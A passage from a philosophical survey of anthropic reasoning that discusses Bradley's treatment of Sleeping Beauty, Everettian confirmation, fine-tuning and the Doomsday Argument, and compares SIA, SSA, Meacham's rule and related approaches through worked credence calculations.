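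Wilson adds an argument from a version of the Everett view on which branches never split, but are parallel worlds that match until the measurement and differ afterwards. On this version the physicist is just as unsure which world she is in before the measurement as after it, so she loses no certainty. Wilson thinks the choice between splitting and parallel worlds should not affect how past results bear on the theory.

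Bradley answers with two cases. In the first, Beauty has credence 1/2 on Sunday that an even number of stars will be visible on Monday night. The researchers wake her on both days if the number is even, and only on Monday if it is odd. The number need not be a matter of chance, and anyone who thinks it is can substitute another fact. Wilson's reasoning suggests a credence of 1/2 for the stars and 1/3 for the coin. Bradley finds this difference inexplicable, because chance explains only why Beauty started at 1/2, and the dispute is about whether she should change her credence.

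The halfer answer for the stars also implies that Beauty, on learning that it is Monday, would raise her credence in an odd number of stars to 2/3 before any have come out. Wilson should dislike this as much as the 2/3 for a future coin toss.

In the second case, God decides which physics to create by tossing a fair and truly chancy coin. Heads produces a one-outcome world and tails an Everettian one. Wilson now seems to need the thirder's answer, which makes Everettian quantum mechanics easy to confirm. But it is hard to see why our evidence about physics should depend on whether God tossed a coin or chose the physics himself.

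Bradley is more convincing about chance, but Elga's reasoning doesn't really depend on chance. A Beauty who knows that it is Monday, and hasn't yet seen the sky, seems to know exactly as much about the number of stars as she did on Sunday. This gives her a good reason to have credence 1/2 in an odd number, given that it is Monday. The rest of the argument for 1/3 then follows as it does for the coin.

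It doesn't follow that every thirder must accept easy evidence for Everett. Elga's argument depends on a position like Monday, which exists on both hypotheses and at which Beauty's credence should be 1/2. The spin measurement has no such position, because the one-outcome view has a single branch, which may be Up or Down, and Bradley concedes that nothing makes it the first of Everett's two branches rather than the second.

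In God's Gambling Game, a theory Wilson invented, God creates one branch at every measurement and then tosses a coin to decide whether to add another. The first branch corresponds to Monday in Sleeping Beauty, and Wilson agrees that someone certain of this theory should come to favour two branches after a measurement. He sees no harm in that, because the shift happens within a theory that nobody has reason to believe. Bradley's example of an indecisive God includes the coin toss but has no branch that counts as the first, so Elga's argument still lacks its starting point.

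Thirders can't defend their other arguments for 1/3 this way. Titelbaum's calculation applies directly to the Everettian case, and so does the argument from counting awakenings. If God created many worlds, tossing his coin for each, about two-thirds of the observers after one measurement would live in Everettian worlds. A thirder could count each observer by the weight of her branch, so that the two observers in an Everettian world add up to one, but would then have to explain why Beauty's awakenings each count in full. Bradley's challenge is therefore stronger against particular arguments for 1/3 than against 1/3 itself.

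### A recent defence of 1/2 in both cases

Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, supports Bradley's pair of answers with different arguments. Zhang's quantum version of the problem assumes the Everett interpretation and uses a quantum coin to decide when Beauty wakes. Zhang reasons that the coin produces a heads world and a tails world, each with weight 1/2, and that Beauty's credence in heads should therefore be 1/2. Hallakoun, Groisman and Vaidman had earlier started with four equal combinations of coin and day, removed the one in which Beauty sleeps, and given 1/3 to each of the others. Zhang objects that this rescaling is unjustified, because weights belong to worlds and there was only one split.

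A thirder can agree about the weights but deny that Beauty's credence on waking should still equal the weight of the heads world when the tails world contains two awakenings. Zhang assumes that it should. The argument also doesn't address Naive Confirmation, which concerns whether the Everett interpretation is true.

For the classical problem with coloured papers, Zhang grants that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3 after she sees red and 1/3 after she sees blue. But Zhang says that seeing red and seeing blue are not exclusive events, because Beauty sees both if the coin lands tails. Each has a probability of 3/4, so their probabilities add up to more than 1. One therefore can't average over them to conclude that her credence in heads was 1/3 beforehand.

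This is true of "Beauty sees red at some point" and "Beauty sees blue at some point". It is not true of what she will see on *this* awakening, which is one colour or the other and never both. Let *r* be her credence that it will be red. Given what Zhang grants, her credence in heads before she looks has to be

*r* × 1/3 + (1 − *r*) × 1/3 = 1/3

This holds for any value of *r*, and Titelbaum had already taken this step in 2008. If Zhang's Beauty has credence 1/2 with her eyes closed, she knows that opening them will lower it to 1/3 whatever she sees, as in Dorr's case of the weather through the skylight. To keep 1/2, a halfer has to deny that seeing red leads to 1/3, as Bradley does. Zhang presents Bradley's method as another way to reach the same result, but the two methods disagree about what Beauty should think once she has seen the paper, and only Bradley's avoids the problem.

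### Fine-tuning

Physicists have found that life depends on the constants of nature being close to their actual values. Bradley writes that if gravity had been a bit stronger, the universe would have collapsed moments after the big bang, and if it had been a bit weaker, matter would have flown apart too fast for molecules to form.

In his simple model of the fine-tuning argument there are either one or two universes, and each has an independent probability *b* of suiting life. The probability that at least one does is

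- *b*, if there is one universe;
- 1 − (1 − *b*)² = *b* + *b*(1 − *b*), if there are two.

The second figure is larger whenever *b* is between 0 and 1. If the procedure is biased toward universes that suit life, so that we are sure to observe one if it exists, the two figures are also the likelihoods of our evidence. With *b* = 1/2, they are 1/2 and 3/4, and credence in two universes rises from 1/2 to 3/5. As *b* approaches zero, that credence approaches 2/3, the same value as in Uncertain Small Ball.

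Bradley recognises that full bias is too strong an assumption. A universe with suitable constants might have no suitable planet, or might contain creatures other than us. He therefore introduces *s*, the probability that we observe suitable constants if exactly one universe has them. He assumes that this probability is still only *s* if both universes have them, which is unfavourable to the multiverse hypothesis. The likelihoods become *sb* and *s*[*b* + *b*(1 − *b*)]. Since *s* multiplies both, it cancels, and the credences are the same as before. He needs only the weaker assumption that a second universe gives us another chance to exist and observe something.

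Ian Hacking and Roger White deny that fine-tuning is evidence for many universes. Hacking compares the argument to a gambler's inference, on seeing a double six, that there have probably been many rolls that evening. Earlier rolls make it more likely that a double six comes up at some time, but not on *this* roll. White likewise argues that other universes don't make it more likely that *ours* suits life. In Bradley's model, if we could exist only in the first universe, both likelihoods would be *sb* and credence would stay at 1/2.

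Bradley (2009), in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, replies that the answer depends on how the universe with life comes to be observed. The gambler would have seen this roll whatever the result, whereas nobody could have observed a universe without life. If someone had let the gambler sleep until a double six came up, the gambler could reasonably guess on waking that there had been many rolls. The chance of being woken is 1/36 with one roll and about 64% with up to 36 rolls.

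Bradley also thinks we could have existed in a different universe. He adds that even if we couldn't, more universes would make it more likely that our particular universe exists. Suppose there are *N* possible universes, ours among them, and one or two of them come into existence at random. The likelihoods are then *sb*/*N* and 2*sb*/*N*, and credence in two universes rises to 2/3 for every value of *b*. It would rise just as far if every universe were certain to suit life, so on this second answer fine-tuning no longer plays any part in the argument. White made a similar complaint in 2003 about the idea that more living creatures would have given him more opportunities to exist.

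Isaacs and colleagues agree with Bradley about the multiverse but don't rely on his model. They compare SSA and SIA with Compartmentalized Conditionalization, the world-eliminating rule that Conitzer criticised. In their example, there is either one universe or four, and the prior probability that there are four is 1/3. Each universe is a room in one of four equally likely colours, with at most one occupant, and you find yourself in a black room. The table shows your new credence that there are four universes.

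| | Every room has an occupant | Each room has a 1/10 chance of an occupant |
|---|---|---|
| **Compartmentalized Conditionalization** | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| **SIA** | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| **SSA** | 0.33 | 0.63 |

All three rules support the multiverse when life is rare. The rarity makes no difference under SIA, which gives the same answer in both columns. SSA supports the multiverse only if life is uncertain, and for two universes it yields exactly Bradley's formula. Compartmentalized Conditionalization has a fault much like Naive Confirmation's. Because it uses only the fact that *someone* has your evidence, reading almost any long book could raise the probability of 10¹⁰⁰ universes from one in a million to near certainty.

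Isaacs and colleagues also prove that other rules agree with these. They assume that universes are independent and alike in their chances, that a person's evidence depends only on what is in their own universe, and that differences irrelevant to anyone's evidence don't affect credence. If each universe has a probability *p* of containing life, any such rule favours *n* universes over one as long as *n* is greater than 1 and less than 1/*p*. If *p* is one in a million, for example, the result covers every multiverse of fewer than a million universes. A second theorem removes the limit on size, provided the evidence would not favour a single universe if all universes were inhabited.

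Bradley's conclusion about fine-tuning therefore doesn't depend on his being a halfer, and a thirder can accept it. Resisting it requires rejecting one of the assumptions, and independence is the easiest to challenge. The universes in actual physical theories are not completely separate, and a God who wanted at least one inhabited universe might take more care over a single universe than over each of many.

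## The Doomsday Argument: what Bradley's model supports

Thirders can agree with Bradley about fine-tuning, but they usually disagree with him about the Doomsday Argument, which Brandon Carter and John Leslie developed. If humanity lasts a long time and spreads to other planets, nearly everyone who ever lives will be born after us, and our place in the order of births would be surprisingly early, whereas it would be ordinary if humanity dies out soon. Defenders of the argument conclude that our place in the order should make us think an early end more likely.

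### One person or two

Bradley simplifies the argument by imagining a world that contains either one person or two, with credence 1/2 in each. Everyone lives in an isolation cubicle and can't tell whether anyone else exists. The first person is person 1, and the second, if there is one, is person 2. You know all this, find yourself in a cubicle, and then learn that you are person 1.

"Person 1 exists" is too weak a statement of what you have learned, since that was certain on both hypotheses. You have learned that *you* are person 1, and for all you knew you could have been person 2. Bradley therefore treats the procedure as random. If there are two people, you had an even chance of being either, so

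P(one person | I am person 1) = 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3

This is the same calculation as in Certain Small Ball with the wide hole. A halfer also uses it to raise Beauty's credence in heads from 1/2 to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday, with heads in place of one person and Monday in place of person 1. A halfer who updates in the ordinary way can't accept one result and reject the other without finding a relevant difference between days and people.

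With larger numbers the shift is alarming. Suppose there will be either 200 billion humans in all or 200 trillion, and that a study of the known dangers gives the smaller total a probability of 5%. Your birth rank is about 100 billion. If your rank is a random draw from everyone who ever lives, the probability of having exactly that rank is a thousand times greater on the smaller total:

P(200 billion | my rank) = (0.05 × 1000) / (0.05 × 1000 + 0.95) ≈ 0.98

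### The direction of the shift and its size

Bradley then says the argument doesn't need a random procedure, only a nonzero probability that you are person 2, a point he had made with Branden Fitelson in 2003. Let *p* be the probability that you are person 1 if there are two people. When you learn that you are person 1, your credence that there is only one person becomes 1/(1 + *p*), which is above 1/2 whenever *p* is below 1.

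That establishes the direction of the shift but not its size. If *p* is 0.99, credence moves only from 0.5 to about 0.503, which is too small a shift to count as a doomsday argument.

A small change to the cubicles has the same effect. Suppose the experimenters also keep 98 unnumbered people in identical cubicles, whether or not person 2 exists, and until you hear your number you could be anyone in the cubicles. The probability of being person 1 is then 1/99 if there is no person 2 and 1/100 if there is. Learning that you are person 1 again raises your credence that there is no person 2 to only 0.503, even though the procedure is random.

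In the larger example, *q* is your probability of being among the first 200 billion people if there will be 200 trillion. A random draw makes *q* equal to 1/1000. If *q* is 1/2, your credence in the smaller total rises from 5% to about 9.5%, and it passes 50% only if *q* is below about 5.3%. So the frightening version of the argument needs something close to the random draw.

It isn't obvious that anyone alive can reasonably make that assumption. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, points out that if the two totals differ because of some future extinction event, anyone who knows that the event is still to come has already ruled out the later birth ranks. Learning her exact rank should then have little or no effect. A defender of the argument can ask what she should believe after setting aside her knowledge of when she lives. But halfers object when Hansen uses similar imagined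 ignorance in the Sleeping Beauty problem. The cases differ a little, because someone with amnesia could wonder what century it is, but nobody can wonder whether she is asleep. Still, the ignorance is real in Bradley's cubicles and mostly imaginary for actual people.

### Cancelling the shift with SIA

Many people who reject the Doomsday Argument appeal to the Self-Indication Assumption, which multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the number of people who would exist if it were true. In the cubicle example, this lowers your credence that there is only one person from 1/2 to 1/3 before you learn your number. Learning that you are person 1 then halves the weight of the two-person hypothesis, which returns your credence to 1/2.

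The cancellation is also exact with the larger numbers. SIA changes the odds of the smaller total from 5:95 to 5:95,000, a credence of about 0.005%. Learning your birth rank then multiplies those odds by 1,000, which restores the original 5%.

Bradley objects that SIA can't be applied only to the future of humanity. The Everett interpretation implies vastly more observers than a theory on which each measurement has one outcome, so under SIA your existence alone would favour Everett enormously. In the doomsday case, learning your birth rank cancels the shift SIA produces. The shift towards Everett isn't cancelled, because on his analysis finding out which branch you are on favours neither theory. After one even split, SIA raises credence in Everett from 1/2 to 2/3, and seeing Up leaves it there.

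He adds that this is a real-life version of Nick Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher, who is sure, without any experiment, that the more populous of two cosmological theories is true. The charge of presumptuousness has some force against Bradley too. In the example above, a person who has studied no dangers to humanity lowers the probability of a long future from 95% to under 2%. Hansen reports that David Manley, in an unpublished manuscript, has shown that principles like Bradley's have consequences as presumptuous as those of SIA.

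To explain why SIA should be true, Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock offered what they called a "just-so story", in which some process picks the actual people at random from a stock of possible people, so a larger population gives each possible person a better chance of existing. Thomas replies that even if this were so, I might know that I exist without evidence, and then my existence couldn't be evidence for anything. He thinks the story rests on a confusion between what might not have happened and what I could be uncertain about.

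### Refusing to update

Meacham's double-halfer rule avoids the shift without SIA. "I am person 1" is compatible with there being one person or two, so under his rule, learning it leaves both credences at 1/2. Bradley finds this implausible in such a simple case.

A referee for his article replied that most people want to reject the Doomsday Argument, and that Meacham may have shown them how. Bradley answers that he finds the rule intuitively far less plausible here than in Sleeping Beauty. He also suspects that the rule is ad hoc, because none of the argument's many critics had proposed anything like it.

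The second point is weak. The critics may have missed a good idea, and a rule that gives the same verdict in both problems isn't ad hoc just because its author developed it for one of them. The objection from Sleeping Beauty, that a double halfer has to give up ordinary updating, is stronger. But giving it up may seem more acceptable to someone who would otherwise have to accept a 98% probability of doom.

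*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that every view other than SIA must accept the Doomsday Argument and even stranger conclusions. Meacham's rule appears to be an exception, at least in the cubicles case.

### Existential bias

Hansen accepts Bradley's method of modelling how people get their evidence but thinks he applied it badly. In the doomsday model, if there is only one person, you are certain to be that person. Hansen asks why the model doesn't allow that you might never have existed. He calls the assumption "existential bias" and finds a weaker form of it in Bradley's treatment of fine-tuning, which assumes that you exist if anyone does. Hansen compares this to letting you jump the queue of possible people waiting to exist.

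The urns make the assumption hard to notice, because a ball drawn from an urn must have been in it. Hansen suggests an experiment in which someone picks a sample ball before deciding which balls to put in the urn. The sample might not end up in the urn, just as I might not have existed.

In Bradley's model, how the world is and who I am are independent. There will be either one trillion people or two trillion, with probability 1/2 each, and I am equally likely to be a possible member of the first trillion or of the second. This gives four combinations with probability 1/4 each. In one of them I don't exist, because I belong to the second trillion and there are only one trillion people. My existence rules that combination out, so the probability of the smaller total falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Learning that I am in the first trillion rules out another combination and brings that probability back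 to 1/2. Hansen notes that using SIA and SSA together gives the same result.

Hansen acknowledges that, in the quantum case, one's own existence raises credence in the Everett interpretation from 1/2 to 2/3, because both possible observers exist if it is true and only one does if it is false. Seeing Up doesn't lower that credence again. Similarly, if there may be one universe or two, one's existence raises credence in two to 2/3, and would do so even if every universe were certain to suit life. A multiverse makes it more likely that one's own universe exists, not that a given universe suits life. Hansen also sides with the Presumptuous Philosopher. If there are either 10²⁴ or 10³⁶ observers and the scientific evidence favors neither number, he would be virtually certain of the larger. Otherwise, he says, he would have to treat his own existence as more assured than that of other possible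 people, which he considers the real presumption.

A variation on the cubicles example helps show where the disagreement lies. The experimenters create either both Ann and Ben or only one of them, chosen by a fair draw. If they create both, a fair draw determines who gets cubicle 1. If they create only one, that person gets cubicle 1. Two outsiders start with credence 1/2 in each hypothesis.

- The first outsider asks whether Ann exists and is in cubicle 1, and hears that she is. This had probability 1/2 on both hypotheses, so the outsider's credence stays at 1/2.
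- The second asks for the details of a randomly chosen occupant and hears "Ann, cubicle 1". This had probability 1/2 if there is one person and 1/4 if there are two, so credence in one person rises to 2/3.

Ann knows everything that both outsiders know. Hansen thinks she should reason like the first, and defends this by imagining an observer who exists necessarily and is certain to hear of her creation if it happens. He mentions that an observer could instead hear about her through a random choice among existing people, but dismisses this as irrelevant. Bradley's model matches the second outsider. By Bradley's own standard, the answer depends on the selection procedure, but nobody literally used either procedure to select Ann's point of view. If the experimenters had been certain to create Ann, the first outsider would also have reached 2/3, because Ann would certainly have been in cubicle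 1 if they created one person and would have had an even chance of being there if they created two.

So Bradley can get his answer even from the first outsider's procedure, if Ann is guaranteed to exist. He could defend that guarantee by saying that his probabilities are credences, and that nobody has ever had a credence below 1 in her own existence. He doesn't appear to have answered Hansen in print, since his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists no reply.

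### Which credence should be 1/2?

Joseph Halpern's 2015 paper *The Role of the Protocol in Anthropic Reasoning* takes an approach close to Bradley's. Hansen describes the two protocols Halpern considers, using totals of one and two trillion people. In the first, Nature chooses the total with even odds and then gives me a random rank among the people who will exist. Learning that I am in the first trillion raises the probability of the smaller total from 1/2 to 2/3, as in Bradley's model.

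In the second protocol, Nature first chooses my rank at random from two trillion. If the rank falls in the first trillion, Nature tosses a coin to choose the total. If it falls in the second, the total must be two trillion. My credence in the smaller total starts at 1/4 and rises to 1/2 when I learn that I am in the first trillion. Birth rank still confirms an early end, but my final credence is no higher than the chance set by the coin toss.

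Halpern prefers the second protocol for doomsday, arguing that who you are comes first and that how long the universe lasts is only one of many questions you could then ask. Hansen replies that even though you must exist before you can ask questions, Nature need not have settled your existence before anything else. The second protocol also fits poorly with Sleeping Beauty. If Nature chose the day first and tossed a coin only if that day was Monday, Beauty's credence in heads on waking would be 1/4, which Hansen calls obviously unreasonable.

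Thomas reaches 1/2 from a principle about chance. He holds that your credences should match the known chances when your other evidence is *fully self-locating*, meaning that it picks out at most one position for you in each possible world. In his example, humanity has an even chance of totalling 100 billion people or 100 quadrillion, and you learn that you are the 70 billionth. You know your exact position only after learning your rank, so that is when your credence in each total should be 1/2. Before that, you should have been about a million times more confident in the larger total. Thomas admits that this sounds ridiculous, but says that knowing nothing about who or when you are would be a ridiculous position to be in.

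The same principle gives Beauty a credence of 1/3 in heads. If she learned that it was Monday, she would know her position in both worlds, so her credence in heads should be 1/2. Heads on Monday and tails on Monday must therefore be equally likely before she learns this. If she learned instead that it was either Monday after heads or Tuesday after tails, she would again have one position in each world, so these two must also be equally likely. All three possibilities therefore get 1/3. Unlike Elga's argument, this one doesn't assume that Monday and Tuesday are equally likely after tails.

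Applied to Bradley's cubicles, with a fair coin deciding the number of people, the approaches give these credences in the one-person hypothesis:

| | Before learning the number | After learning "I am person 1" |
|---|---|---|
| **Bradley; Halpern's first protocol** | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **Meacham's rule** | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **SIA; Hansen; Thomas** | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| **Halpern's second protocol** | 1/4 | 1/2 |

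Everyone except Meacham agrees that "I am person 1" confirms the one-person hypothesis. They disagree about whether the coin's probability of 1/2 applies before or after one learns this. *The Noonday Argument* (2021), which uses a version of Sleeping Beauty as a direct model of doomsday, describes a similar choice between starting with a bias against the short run and ending with a bias against the long one. Bradley's proof of confirmation doesn't determine which option is right, so it can't by itself establish that doom is more likely than one would estimate from the known dangers.

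Thomas's principle also has difficulties. If the larger population consisted of a million distant groups of people exactly like those in the smaller one, my evidence could never pick out a single position, and I should be extremely confident in the larger population. Thomas accepts this. His principle also doesn't directly cover theories that have no known chance of being true, such as Everett's. He suggests extending it by replacing chances with the plausibility judgements of someone who already knows her position. If that person assigns Everett's theory a probability of 1/2, and each branch counts as one position, the expected number of observers who see Up is 1 on Everett's theory and 1/2 on the alternative. The extended principle then assigns Everett's theory 2/3, the result that Bradley holds against SIA.

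### Full Indexical Conditioning

In an astrobiology paper, *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) agree with Bradley about doomsday. They develop a method called Full Indexical Conditioning, which Neal had mentioned briefly in 2006 as an alternative to his own. The method multiplies the probability that a person with exactly your memories and circumstances exists by the probability that you are that person, if you are chosen at random from everyone who exists.

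Your circumstances include your birth rank *k*. If humanity totals *N* people, and *N* is at least *k*, the first probability is tiny and doesn't depend on *N*, and the second is 1/*N*. In the cubicles example, this favours the one-person hypothesis by 2 to 1 and raises credence in it to 2/3. Neal uses only the first probability, so on his method birth rank rules out totals below *k* and otherwise changes nothing.

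Brewer and colleagues add the second probability because they think Neal's method lets a person infer far too much from her own existence. On one set of starting assumptions, the method would let someone who had spent her whole life in a jail cell be 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets. With both probabilities, she can infer from her existence only that the universe was likely enough to contain at least one observer. Bradley reasons the same way about fine-tuning, so one rule covers the two cases that Hansen suspected him of treating differently.

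But it doesn't answer the charge of existential bias. Brewer and colleagues compare their method to running a simulation that returns the details of one randomly chosen inhabitant, if there are any. The second outsider uses the same procedure, and Hansen asked why anyone should reason that way about herself.

They also accept the odd consequence that the last human alive, if she knew she was the last, should count her position as evidence against a large past population. They argue that the effect would be small, because she could hardly be sure there were no other survivors and would know far more about the past than we know about the future. They describe the factor of 1/*N* as modest, but in the example with 200 billion and 200 trillion people it comes to 1,000.

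Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of reference class doesn't affect the conclusions as long as the class is large enough. For doomsday, whether this holds depends heavily on what one assumes about the other members of the class. If the class includes 10¹⁸ observers on other planets who exist whatever happens to humanity, its total size is almost the same under both hypotheses. By the same formula, a 5% credence that there will be only 200 billion humans then stays at about 5%.
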